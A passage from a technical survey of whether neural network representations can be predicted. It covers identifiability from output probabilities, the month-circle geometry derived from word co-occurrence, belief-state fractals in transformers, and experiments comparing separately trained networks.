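Nobody has a complete description of the lowest-loss solutions for general nonlinear networks, so Braun and colleagues used simulations. They trained a network with 1,024 ReLU units to recognise handwritten digits, starting from small weights. They then altered its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants. They required the predicted digit to stay the same for every training image, but not the exact output values.

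They also made changes that leave the outputs the same, such as rescaling hidden units, duplicating them, or adding units with no outgoing weights. These changes were enough to produce a similarity matrix that did not reflect the task. As in the linear theory, the altered networks had the same test error without noise, but their error rose faster when noise was added to the weights, although duplicated units partly averaged the noise out. These simulations show that other representations exist in nonlinear networks, but training alone did not produce them.

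A weight penalty would undo some of these changes, since it shrinks the weights of units that have no effect on the output. However, it doesn't always leave a unique representation, as a comparison of network A from the XOR example with a third ReLU network shows.

- Network C: $h_1 = \mathrm{relu}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, $h_2 = \mathrm{relu}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$, $y = 1 - h_1 - h_2$.

Network C also computes XOR, but it gives (0, 1) and (1, 0) the same code, whereas A gives (0, 0) and (1, 1) the same code. If we rescale each unit to balance its incoming and outgoing weights, both networks have a sum of squared weights of $4\sqrt2$, or about 5.7. (This leaves out the biases, which penalties often exempt.)

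No ReLU network with one hidden layer can compute XOR with a sum of squared weights below $4\sqrt2$. The outputs of any network that computes XOR must satisfy $y(0,1) + y(1,0) - y(0,0) - y(1,1) = 2$. A hidden unit with incoming weights of length $\lVert w\rVert$ and outgoing weight $v$ contributes at most $|v|\lVert w\rVert/\sqrt2$ to this total, and its squared weights add up to at least $2|v|\lVert w\rVert$, which gives the bound. Network B's sum is about 8.5 even after rescaling, so the penalty rules it out. But A and C both reach the minimum, and the CKA between their hidden layers is only 0.2.

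### Networks that output probabilities

Classifiers and language models output a probability for each possible label. For a language model, the labels are the tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves that, under certain conditions, two such networks that output identical probabilities have the same last hidden layer up to an invertible linear map.

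Let $f(x)$ be the $M$ activations in the last hidden layer for input $x$, and let $g(y)$ be the vector of output weights for label $y$. The network's probabilities are

$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{f(x)\cdot g(y')}}.$$

The exponents $f(x)\cdot g(y)$ are the logits. When we divide the probabilities of two labels $a$ and $b$, the denominators cancel:

$$\log\frac{p(a\mid x)}{p(b\mid x)} = \bigl(g(a)-g(b)\bigr)\cdot f(x).$$

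If a second network, with $f'$ and $g'$, gives the same probabilities, it gives the same value on the right-hand side for every pair of labels. Choose $M$ pairs and put their difference vectors into the columns of a matrix $L$ for the first network and $L'$ for the second. Then $L^\top f(x) = L'^\top f'(x)$ for every input. If both matrices are invertible,

$$f'(x) = (L'^\top)^{-1}L^\top f(x).$$

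The matrix in front of $f(x)$ does not depend on $x$, so a single linear map relates the two hidden layers on all inputs.

This conclusion is weaker than saying that the similarity matrix is unique. Solutions 1 and 2 of the linear example are also related by an invertible linear map, yet their similarity matrices differ. Such a map does preserve the information available to a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property from a weighted sum of hidden activations. Any probe that works on one network therefore has an equally accurate counterpart on the other.

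*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to networks whose last hidden layers have different sizes. It shows that the outputs determine only the part of the hidden layer that affects the probabilities. For example, if a hidden layer has three dimensions but the output weight vectors differ in only two of them, the third can contain anything. A probe that relies on the third dimension may work on one network and fail on another with identical output probabilities.

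### Whether language models meet the assumptions

The first assumption is that there are enough labels to find $M$ independent difference vectors, which takes at least $M+1$. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, has about 50,000 tokens and a last hidden layer of at most a few thousand units. In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) note that GPT-3, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B also have enough tokens. Having enough tokens doesn't guarantee that $M$ of the difference vectors are independent, but Roeder and colleagues argue that random starting weights make an exact failure of this condition vanishingly unlikely.

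The theorem also requires the two models to use the same set of tokens, and many pairs of language models do not. Marconato and colleagues suggest that a similar result may hold for the tokens two models have in common, but they have not proved it.

The assumption of identical probabilities fails most clearly, because separately trained models almost never have exactly equal probabilities in practice. Two models would meet the assumption if each matched the true distribution of text exactly, but Marconato and colleagues give two reasons why this may be impossible. The limited size of the last hidden layer restricts which distributions a model can represent, and the formula above gives every token a positive probability, whereas some sequences may never occur in real text.

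### When the probabilities are only nearly equal

We might hope that nearly equal probabilities would give nearly equivalent representations. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that they need not, if we measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p') = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p'(y)}.$$

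This is the natural measure to try because the usual training loss for these models, cross-entropy, exceeds its lowest possible value by the KL divergence from the data distribution to the model's.

The problem comes from unlikely labels. Suppose two classifiers both give a picture of a truck a 99.9% chance of being a truck. The first gives "car" 0.09% and "ship" 0.01%, and the second reverses these. The KL divergence between their predictions is less than 0.002, so the difference barely affects the training loss. But the log ratio of "car" to "ship" is about +2.2 in one network and −2.2 in the other. The identifiability proof uses these ratios to relate the networks' hidden layers.

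Nielsen and colleagues turned this into a general construction. They start with a network whose hidden codes form one cluster per label, then build a second network with the clusters arranged differently. Lengthening the output weight vectors makes both networks more confident without changing their hidden codes. In one example, increasing the length from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence between their output distributions from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation between the hidden layers, which is 1 when a linear map relates them perfectly, never rose above 0.001.

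Something similar happened when Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers with only two units in the last hidden layer. Two of the classifiers had almost equal test losses but arranged some of the clusters differently. The KL divergence between them was about 1.1, however, so they performed similarly without assigning nearly equal probabilities.

Closeness in the logits does give a guarantee. Let $d^2$ be the average squared distance between two networks' logits, after subtracting each network's mean logit for each input. Nielsen and colleagues prove in the 2026 paper that the mean canonical correlation between the hidden layers is at least

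$$1 - \frac{d^2}{M\mu},$$

where $\mu$ is the variance of one network's logits in the weakest of their $M$ main directions. If the logits hardly vary in some direction, $\mu$ is tiny and the guarantee may be empty.

A small KL divergence also limits $d^2$ if no label's probability falls below some $\tau$ between 0 and 1/3, but the limit is very loose:

$$d^2 \le \frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\,\mathrm{KL}.$$

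With 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ can be at most 1/50,000, which makes the factor in front of the KL divergence at least 23 million. Even a KL divergence of 0.001 would then guarantee only that $d^2$ is below about 23,000.

Nielsen and colleagues compared two ways of training student networks to imitate a teacher. Some students minimised the KL divergence from the teacher's probabilities, and others matched its logits. On a simple artificial task, both kinds of student classified 99.9% of examples correctly, but the mean canonical correlation with the teacher's hidden layer was 0.58 for the KL students and 0.999 for the logit students. In a task with pictures of birds, the teacher had learned to represent attributes such as crest colour. Linear probes on the KL students identified these attributes only slightly better than chance, even though the students classified the birds well. Probes on students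 trained with one version of the logit loss came within 17 percentage points of probes on the teacher.

All these identifiability results apply only to the last hidden layer. Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 paper that extending them to earlier layers remains an open problem. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 and found that the last layers were closer to being linear maps of one another than the three earlier layers they examined. This fits the theory, although the original theorem does not cover these four models because their hidden layers have different widths.

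## Representations calculated from the data in advance

We can calculate the geometry of word embeddings from counts of which words appear near each other in text, because we know enough about the task and about which of its lowest-loss solutions training will reach.

### From word counts to a circle of months

A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word. The word2vec algorithm learns embeddings by, in effect, training a network with one linear hidden layer and a separate input for each word. A word's embedding is the hidden layer's output for that word. Words that often appear together get embeddings that point in similar directions.

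Several groups had already found geometric patterns in the activations of language models. Representations of the months lie roughly on a circle, those of historical years lie along a curve, and a linear probe can recover a city's latitude and longitude. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives all three patterns from text statistics.

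Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that words $i$ and $j$ appear near each other, and let $P_i$ be the overall frequency of word $i$. For unrelated words, $P_{ij} = P_iP_j$. The normalized co-occurrence matrix measures the departure from this:

$$M^\star_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac12(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}.$$

Its entries lie between −2 and 2. A pair that appears together three times as often as it would by chance has an entry of 1, and an unrelated pair has an entry of 0.

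Karkada and other researchers had shown in 2025 that word2vec approximately factorizes this matrix. With $d$ dimensions, the embeddings capture its $d$ leading eigenvectors. An eigenvector $\phi$ is a pattern of values, one per word, that the matrix only rescales: $M^\star\phi = \lambda\phi$. The coordinate of word $i$ in dimension $\mu$ is then

$$W_{i\mu} = \phi_\mu(i)\,\sqrt{|\lambda_\mu|}.$$

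This formula depends on an assumption about how training starts. word2vec learns two vectors for each word, which form two matrices $W$ and $W'$. Only the product $WW'^\top$ has to match $M^\star$, so different pairs of matrices can fit equally well, as in the linear networks of Braun and colleagues. Karkada and colleagues remove this freedom by starting $W'$ as a rotated copy of $W$, a balance that very small training steps preserve.

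The months enter through a symmetry. Once we correct for how common each month's name is, January and March appear together about as often as June and August, because both pairs are two months apart. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry. If $C(d)$ is the entry of $M^\star$ for two months $d$ apart, each row of the 12 × 12 block for the months is the previous row shifted by one place. Now apply this block to a wave $\cos(kx)$ that goes through a whole number of cycles in a year:

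$$\sum_d C(d)\cos\bigl(k(x+d)\bigr) = \Bigl(\sum_d C(d)\cos(kd)\Bigr)\cos(kx).$$

The sine terms cancel because $C(d) = C(-d)$. The result is the original wave multiplied by a constant, so the wave is an eigenvector. The sine wave of the same frequency is another eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. Together the two waves give month $x$ the coordinates $(\cos kx, \sin kx)$, a point on a circle. When the waves have one cycle per year, the months lie around this circle in calendar order.

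The eigenvalues determine how much each frequency matters. Karkada and colleagues found that the co-occurrence of months falls off roughly exponentially with the interval between them. If we scale the year to length 2 and call the decay length $s$, the variance that each wave of frequency $n$ carries is proportional, for a large set of equally spaced words, to

$$a_n^2 = \frac{2s}{1 + s^2k_n^2}, \qquad k_n = \pi n.$$

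When $s = 1$, which is half a year, $a_1^2 \approx 0.184$ and $a_2^2 \approx 0.049$, so the first pair of dimensions has about 3.7 times the variance of the second. The exact formula for twelve months gives a ratio of about 3.5. The first pair has about 61% of the total variance, so the months lie near a circle but not exactly on one. The ratio in the large-set formula is below 4 for every $s$, so the second pair never becomes negligible. The coordinates in the second pair rise and fall twice on each trip round the circle, which bends it into a saddle shape like the edge of a Pringle crisp. Earlier researchers had also reported this saddle.

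Historical years don't wrap around, so the calculation changes at the ends of the range. The waves no longer fit a whole number of cycles, and the result is an open curve with smaller ripples.

### Checks in word embeddings and language models

Karkada and colleagues counted word pairs in about 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia, using the 25,000 most common words. They estimated $s$ from these counts rather than from the embeddings, so the predicted curves were not fitted to the measured ones. For months and years, the predicted waves had the right shapes and relative sizes, but usually not the right absolute sizes. The simplest version of the theory assumes that $M^\star$ has no negative eigenvalues, but the real matrix has about as many negative ones as positive ones.

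Karkada and colleagues obtained the embeddings by calculating the eigenvectors of $M^\star$ directly, without running word2vec. The match therefore confirms that Wikipedia has the assumed symmetry and roughly exponential decay, but it doesn't test whether training finds the eigenvectors. That claim depends on the 2025 result.

No theorem covers a full language model. The researchers gave Google's Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and recorded its activations. The months again formed a circle. When the prompt was only the name of a month, "May" was out of place, presumably because it is also a verb, but in the longer prompt this distortion faded from layer to layer. Other features of the activations were unrelated to time or place. Because Gemma processes numbers digit by digit, its activations for 1735, 1835 and 1935 were similar. For US states,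 the leading direction separated two-token names from the rest, and the researchers left it out. The directions after it varied slowly across the map, as the theory implies, and so did those of EmbeddingGemma, a model that turns whole texts into vectors. The researchers judged the theory's agreement with both models by comparing plots.

For the circle, the curve of years and the decoding of coordinates, Karkada and colleagues are explaining patterns that others had already seen. They also make two predictions that they describe as new:

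- If we plot any two dimensions of the embeddings against each other, the words should trace a Lissajous curve, the figure that two waves of different frequencies draw together. The years did so in the Wikipedia embeddings, and so did the 365 calendar dates. The curves for years had kinks at the two world wars, which so many articles discuss that the symmetry partly breaks down.
- A linear probe should recover a word's position more accurately as we give it more dimensions. For a large set of words on a loop, the squared error with $r$ dimensions is at most $0.61/(r/2 - 1/2)$ of the variance, or about 6% with 21 dimensions. Probes for the years 1900 to 2020 improved at roughly the predicted rate on the words used to fit them.

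Both are real advance predictions, but Karkada and colleagues tested them on the Wikipedia embeddings and not on Gemma.

### The circle without the counts that seemed to produce it

The abstract of the paper describes a test in which the researchers remove every sentence that mentions two months. In the experiment itself, they edited the matrix, setting $P_{ij} = P_iP_j$ for every pair of months, so that the whole 12 × 12 block became zero. (Deleting the sentences would also have changed how often months appear near other words.)

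In the simplest version of the theory, an embedding with as many dimensions as words would reproduce these zeros, and the circle would disappear. With 1,000 dimensions, however, the circle reappeared in the right order, and the similarity matrix of the months was close to the counts the researchers had erased.

The information needed to rebuild the circle came from other words. "Ski" appears near "December" more than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. Karkada and colleagues model this by giving every seasonal word its own peak time of year. If there are $N$ such words, the eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to $N$, but erasing the months' co-occurrences with one another changes only 144 entries of the matrix, which is too few to move the leading eigenvectors when $N$ is large. Consistent with this, the months plus ten strongly seasonal words were enough to rebuild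 the circle, while the months plus the number words "one" to "seventeen" were not.

The result makes the prediction more robust, since the prediction doesn't depend on one small set of counts. It also makes the cause harder to isolate. For example, filtering out the sentences that list the months would not keep a model from learning their order.

### Belief states and a predicted fractal

Karkada and colleagues had to measure the structure of their data, but researchers who generate their own training data know its structure exactly. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) used this knowledge to predict representations with a far less obvious shape.

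They start from a random process with hidden states. One of their examples repeats the pattern 0, 1, random digit. An observer who joins in the middle doesn't know which of the three positions comes next. The belief state is the probability that an ideal observer assigns to each position, given the digits so far. If $\eta$ is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, and $T^{(x)}$ contains the probabilities of emitting the token $x$ while moving from each state to each other state, the new belief after seeing $x$ is

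$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1}.$$

The denominator, in which $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

| Digits seen | Fixed 0 comes next | Fixed 1 comes next | Random digit comes next | Chance that the next digit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
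| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

Three of these beliefs give the same forecast for the next digit but different forecasts for the one after it. After "0, 1", for example, the digit after next is certain to be 0. A network that must predict every digit in a long sequence therefore benefits from distinguishing these beliefs, even though its training loss measures only its prediction of the next digit at each step.

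When a process has three hidden states, each belief about the current state is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one state. In their main experiment, Shai and colleagues used a process called Mess3, in which each token gives only partial evidence about the hidden state. Each new token moves the belief by one of three fixed rules, and applying these rules repeatedly produces a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Anyone who knows the process can draw this fractal before training a network.

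The researchers then trained a transformer on Mess3 sequences and examined its residual stream, which in this model is a list of 64 numbers that each layer reads and adds to. They used linear regression to find the weighted sums of these numbers that came closest to the correct beliefs. These sums clearly reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of 0.0004, or a typical error of about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

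Three checks suggest that the fractal was not just a product of fitting the regression to the activations. The pattern appeared only gradually during training. A regression fitted to 20% of the data worked about as well on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, which keeps the target fractal but breaks its link to the sequences, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle.

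In a second process, each pair of random digits is followed by a digit that is 1 if exactly one of the two was 1. This process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next digit. Distances between the decoded beliefs closely matched distances between the correct ones ($R^2 = 0.95$, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched distances between next-digit forecasts much less well (0.31). So the network had kept distinctions it didn't need to forecast the next digit. The regression found the whole pattern only when given the activations of all layers together. This fits the theory, because the last layer needs only the next-digit forecast, but the theory had not specified which layers would hold the beliefs.

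These are true advance predictions, but they are not guarantees. Shai and colleagues prove that a recurrent network, which passes its hidden state from one token to the next, needs the information in the belief states to predict optimally. They only conjecture the equivalent for transformers. The beliefs also don't have to be linearly readable. They cite a transformer built by hand at a 2024 hackathon that solves the second task perfectly without a linear copy of the beliefs, although training happened to find solutions that have one.

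Another project at the same hackathon found the belief geometry in recurrent networks. Karkada and colleagues also cite a 2026 follow-up, *Transformers learn factored representations*, as evidence that the geometry of representations follows principles that don't depend on the architecture.

These processes are much simpler than language. Shai and colleagues used processes with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. For real text, nobody can list the hidden states, and a full belief over them would need more dimensions than the residual stream has. A language model would have to compress that belief, and the theory does not yet specify what form the compression would take. The experiments show that the network represents its beliefs, but not how it updates them.

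### Following the first step of training

The calculations so far describe the end of training. Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, instead calculate what the first step does. They consider an infinitely wide linear network with one output, scaled so that its hidden layers change. Let $K_x$ be the similarity matrix of the $n$ inputs (divided by the number of values in each input), $y$ the column of targets and $\eta$ the step size. After one step of gradient descent, the similarity matrix of hidden layer $\ell$ (divided by its width) is

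$$K_\ell = K_x + \frac{\eta^2 d_\ell}{n^2}\,K_x\,y\,y^\top K_x, \qquad d_\ell = 1^2 + 2^2 + \dots + \ell^2.$$

Suppose the two inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which start with a similarity of 0. If both targets are 1, the inputs' similarity in layer $\ell$ rises to $\eta^2d_\ell/16$. If the targets are 1 and −1, it falls to $-\eta^2d_\ell/16$. The change is 14 times as large in the third layer as in the first.

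This formula requires no measurements of the network, which is rare, but it covers only one step and no nonlinearity. Bhandarkar and Hanin also found that the new features help a simple regression on new data if the inputs vary strongly along a direction that matters for the targets. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the new features give no improvement over a well-tuned regression on the starting features.

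### The neural feature ansatz

An ansatz is a formula that researchers adopt because it seems to work, before anyone has derived it. Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed the neural feature ansatz for trained networks in 2024. Let $W_1$ be the first layer's weights and $J(x)$ the slopes of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs. The ansatz is

$$W_1^\top W_1 \;\propto\; \text{average over inputs of } J(x)^\top J(x).$$

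The left side measures how strongly the first layer responds to each direction in the input, and the right side how strongly the final output depends on that direction.

Networks A and B, the two hand-built solutions to XOR, both satisfy it. In A, the output has slope (1, −1) or (−1, 1) almost everywhere, so averaging over inputs between 0 and 1 gives

$$W_1^\top W_1 = \begin{pmatrix}2&-2\\-2&2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \overline{J^\top J} = \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

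For B, all the minus signs become plus signs. So the ansatz is no help in choosing between A and B.

The two linear networks that compute $\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$ are more revealing. For both, $J^\top J = \mathrm{diag}(4,1)$. Solution 1, with the smallest weights, has $W_1^\top W_1 = \mathrm{diag}(2,1)$. The important directions are right, but the first outweighs the second by a factor of two where the ansatz gives four. Solution 2 has

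$$W_1^\top W_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},$$

whose leading direction is 58 degrees away from the correct one. Since solution 2 also has zero loss, the ansatz can't follow from good performance alone. If it holds, it must be because training tends to avoid solutions like this one.

In practice, its accuracy seems closest to that of solution 1. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) calls the ansatz "heuristic and inexact" but reports that it is often strikingly accurate for the leading eigenvectors. Similar formulas hold approximately in deeper layers, for reasons that have only been partly explained.

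The right side of the ansatz uses the slopes of the trained network, so the ansatz cannot predict a representation from the data alone. It could still be useful in an audit. Someone with access only to a network's outputs could estimate the slopes by changing the inputs slightly, and then infer which input directions the first layer amplifies.

Neural collapse is another regularity that researchers found by measurement. Late in the training of a classifier, the last hidden layer's codes for each class bunch tightly around their average, and these averages spread out evenly. With ten classes, the cosine between any two centred averages is −1/9. Theorists later showed that this arrangement minimises the usual classification loss with a small weight penalty. The law is precise but reveals very little about what the layer represents, because in a fully collapsed network the codes for cats are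 exactly as far from those for dogs as from those for trucks.

### Whether a general theory is possible

Simon and colleagues argue that results like these are the beginnings of a real science, which they call learning mechanics. Karkada is one of the 14 authors, so they are partly judging their own research programme. They point to five kinds of progress. Some simplified networks, such as linear ones, have exact solutions. Infinitely wide networks are easier to analyse than finite ones and still resemble them. Some measured quantities follow simple laws. Engineers can tune the learning rate on a small network and reuse it on a large one, if they scale the network correctly. Networks with different architectures often behave alike, which suggests a common explanation.

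One especially clear measured law is that when developers train a network on all its data at every step, the curvature of the loss in its steepest direction tends to rise to about $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and then hover there. Simple algebra explains the value $2/\eta$. In a bowl of curvature $c$, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by $1 - \eta c$, which exceeds 1 in size when $c > 2/\eta$, so the steps overshoot by more each time. This doesn't explain why the curvature rises to that limit, and nobody has a quantitative explanation for realistic networks.

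Simon and colleagues want the theory to make falsifiable numerical predictions, but its record on representations is mixed so far. Researchers predicted the belief-state fractal and the Lissajous curves before measuring them. In many other cases, including neural collapse and the Fourier features of networks trained on arithmetic, they saw the pattern first and explained it later. A later explanation can be correct, but it has been tested less rigorously because the researchers already knew the result it had to match. Simon and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap for performance. The loss of large models falls along a predictable curve as they grow, but no one can reliably calculate the curve's steepness from the data and the architecture.

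Simon and colleagues also respond to the complaint that decades of work have produced no theory, saying that large networks worth measuring are recent, that the field has grown, and that other sciences took decades too. They agree that the systems theorists understand are primitive compared with a language model, but argue that theories of single components are already useful. They answer critics who think only a model's high-level behaviour matters by comparing their approach to physics, which supports biology and psychology without replacing them. Even if AI systems turn out to be better than people at this research, they argue that human oversight will still need a theory that humans can read.

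The most serious objection to predicting representations seems to be that we need a theory of data more than a theory of networks. Simon and colleagues answer that we need both. The two best cases largely support the objection, because each prediction relied on knowledge of the data that nobody has for most of what a language model learns. Karkada and colleagues predicted the circle from a simple symmetry they had found in the text, and Shai and colleagues predicted the fractal from the process they had written to generate the data.

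Simon and colleagues also limit their aim to describing coarse aggregate statistics, as physicists describe the pressure of a gas without following each molecule, and to being right on average rather than in the worst case. They expect the theory to be too low-level to settle questions of meaning by itself, and they list a formal definition of "feature" among the open problems. So even if the programme succeeds, it may not show whether a particular model contains a particular mechanism. They leave that work to interpretability research, which examines the internal workings of trained networks.

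Aggregate statistics can also miss what makes a representation useful. Göring, London and colleagues (*Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, 2025) examined several common measures of how much a network's features change in training, including 1 minus the CKA between the neural tangent kernels before and after. This measure failed to distinguish image classifiers trained on correct labels from those trained on randomly shuffled labels, which leave nothing to learn that carries over to new images. On an artificial task it did distinguish the two cases at first, but the difference vanished when the researchers multiplied the network's output by 100, even though this barely affected the error on new data. Göring and colleagues conclude that current theories capture the strength of feature learning but not the quality of the features.

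## Experiments comparing separately trained networks

Even when researchers cannot calculate a representation in advance, they can test whether training produces it again. They train several networks with the same data and architecture, change the seed or the order of the training examples, and compare the hidden layers. They can reasonably expect a property that appears in every run to appear in the next one, but they have to examine each network separately for a property that varies.

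In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues paired units with strongly correlated activations across different image classifiers. They found that some features appeared reliably in several networks while others did not. Pairing units also lets us compare the networks' weights. Averaging the weights of network A from the XOR example with those of its swapped copy gave a network with a loss of 1, but if we first swap the copy's units back, the average is network A itself.

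In 2018, Draxler and colleagues and Garipov and colleagues found that paths of low loss often connect minima that look unrelated. Two networks at the ends of such a path can still have different representations. For the two linear networks that compute $\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$, one such path is

$$W_1(t) = \begin{pmatrix}\sqrt2(1-t)+t & t\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2(t) = \mathrm{diag}(2,1)\,W_1(t)^{-1}.$$

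The loss is zero for every $t$ from 0 to 1, but the angle between the hidden codes of the two inputs shrinks from 90 to 45 degrees as $t$ increases.

### The same digits in a different order

Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, tested whether a network's early training still affects its hidden layers after a long period of later training. Mutlu trained pairs of small image classifiers on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Each network had two convolutional layers and a further hidden layer of 128 units, and both networks in a pair started from identical weights. One learned the digits 0–4 and then 5–9, and the other learned 5–9 first. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same images in the same order. Without this shared stage, the two would differ simply because networks tend to forget an earlier task while learning a later one.

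The difference score was 1 minus the CKA between the two networks, averaged over the second convolutional layer and the 128-unit layer. A pair counted as matched once both networks classified at least 97% of the test images correctly and their accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points. Within 10,000 updates of shared training, 16 of the 20 pairs matched. Their average difference score at that point was 0.139, and none scored below 0.103.

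In a separate run with five pairs, Mutlu extended the shared training to 50,000 updates. The average score rose from 0.153 after 10,000 updates to 0.190 after 50,000. With only five pairs, the rise could be due to chance ($p = 0.06$), but the difference showed no sign of fading.

The networks in a pair also disagreed on 2.9% of images at the end of the long run, although the two groups had similar average accuracies of 98.5% and 98.3%. Two networks can disagree only where at least one is wrong, and the groups' average error rates add up to 3.2%. So if Mutlu measured accuracy and disagreement on the same images, the two networks made almost entirely different mistakes.

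The hidden layers nevertheless contained much the same information about the digits. Mutlu froze the networks of all 20 pairs after 10,000 shared updates and trained new linear probes on their 128-unit layers. With 500 labelled examples per digit, the probes' average accuracy differed by only 0.09 percentage points between the two training orders. With 50 examples per digit, probes were 0.58 points more accurate on the networks that had learned 0–4 first, so the order may slightly affect how easily a probe learns from a few examples.

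Splitting the digits into two sets was not necessary. Mutlu repeated the experiment with all ten digits in both early stages, upright in one and rotated 90 degrees in the other. All five pairs matched in accuracy, and their average difference score was 0.162.

Inactive ReLU units may be part of the cause. Mutlu replaced ReLU with LeakyReLU, which multiplies negative values by 0.01, so that inactive units can still learn. At the same learning rate, the score after 50,000 updates was 0.115 with LeakyReLU and 0.155 with ReLU. The LeakyReLU score was lower in all five pairs, though the usual significance tests were inconclusive.

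This is a single author's study of one small architecture on MNIST. Mutlu gives no score for pairs that learned the digits in the same order but saw the individual images in a different order. Without that baseline, we can't tell how much of the 0.139 is due to task order and how much would result from any small change in training. Some of it could also come from harmless rescaling of hidden units, since Mutlu used no weight penalty.

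### The same loss but different later learning

A difference between hidden layers matters more if it affects what the networks can learn next. Yang and Park (2026) studied this in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* by pretraining many networks on one set of tasks and then fine-tuning them, or training them further, on a new task.

Yang and Park pretrained 278 six-layer transformers on data about 5,175 cities. The networks differed only in the seed, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. The data identify each city only by a code and give geometric facts such as the distance between two cities, so a network has to work out where the cities are. Yang and Park then fine-tuned the networks on a new task, which was to give the angle between two lines, each joining two cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all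 in the Americas or all elsewhere. The test questions mixed cities from the two groups, and an answer counted as correct if it was within 10 degrees.

The final pretraining losses all fell within a 5% band, but accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%. Of the 278 runs, 216 scored about 20% or lower, and only 15 reached 30%. About 20% was also the highest score among networks that Yang and Park pretrained without any statement linking the two groups.

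These 15 good runs did not stand out on ordinary measures of performance. Only two were among the 27 runs with the lowest pretraining loss. Accuracy on new questions within one group was no better a guide, since the median run scored 89%. The pretraining seed mattered much more than the fine-tuning seed. It accounted for about 74% of the variance in scores when Yang and Park fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen networks ten times each. When they recombined the starting weights and data orders of ten runs, a run's original score did not predict how its starting weights did with other data orders, or how its data order did with other starting weights.

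To test whether the representation caused these differences, Yang and Park changed it directly. In a separately built version of the experiment, they added each city's true coordinates to the network's activations during both pretraining and fine-tuning. Accuracy on the mixed questions rose from 17% to 90%. When they shuffled the coordinates among the cities, accuracy stayed at 17%, so the improvement depended on the correct geometry.

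They also copied one network's representation into another. They continued pretraining two poor runs with an extra loss term,

$$\lVert h_5(x) - h_5^{\text{good}}(x)\rVert^2,$$

where $h_5$ is the list of activations after the fifth layer and the target comes from one of the best runs. They kept this term during fine-tuning, and the two poor runs then scored 28% and 27%. Training them to imitate the good run's output probabilities instead left them at about 7%, even though their outputs did become more like the good run's.

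Yang and Park then copied each of 274 runs in turn into the same poor run. The recipient's score correlated at 0.70 with the source's own score, measured with a penalty that kept its activations from changing too quickly during fine-tuning. The source's score therefore accounted for about half of the variance in the recipient's. The effect is strong, but copying recovered only part of the gap between the poor run and the best runs, which had scored at least 40%.

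The same penalty helps explain why accuracy within one group had been misleading. Without it, networks with poor representations could still fit the examples by reshaping them. When the penalty was applied, within-group accuracy ranged from 10% to 86% across the 278 runs and tracked accuracy on the mixed questions more closely. Fine-tuning could not easily repair a missing connection. Yang and Park took networks that had never seen a statement linking the two groups and fine-tuned them on such statements, but none of 25 runs then rose above the 20% level on the new task.

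The main results come from this artificial world, but Yang and Park repeated the copying experiment with Pythia, a family of open language models. Pythia's developers had trained each of the two sizes used here with ten different seeds. The task was to combine two facts about invented people, such as the city where someone lives and the country that city is in. In the model with 160 million parameters, copying layer 10 of 12 from a better run raised accuracy from 22% to 40%. A control that tied the model to its own earlier activations reached 26%. In the model with 410 million parameters, copying deep layers beat the control in 22 of 24 settings. Copying early layers gave no extra benefit.

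The representation clearly matters, but Yang and Park did not find out which property makes it good. Simple measurements of its geometry barely correlated with later performance. Their best test before fine-tuning was a linear probe for the answer to the new task, but the tenth of runs that scored highest on it included only seven of the 15 good ones. No one could have reliably predicted how well one of these networks would do by inspecting it before fine-tuning.

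### Large-scale agreement across four seeds

Networks can differ in these ways and still resemble one another on a larger scale. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) compared four training runs, each with a different random seed, of a language model with three million parameters and 16 attention heads, the parts of a transformer that pass information between tokens. They calculated a susceptibility for each head and each token in context. The susceptibility is negative if changes to the head that worsen the model's overall predictions also tend to make that token less likely, and positive if they tend to make it more likely. Each token thus gets a list of 16 numbers, and the heads affect tokens with similar lists in similar ways.

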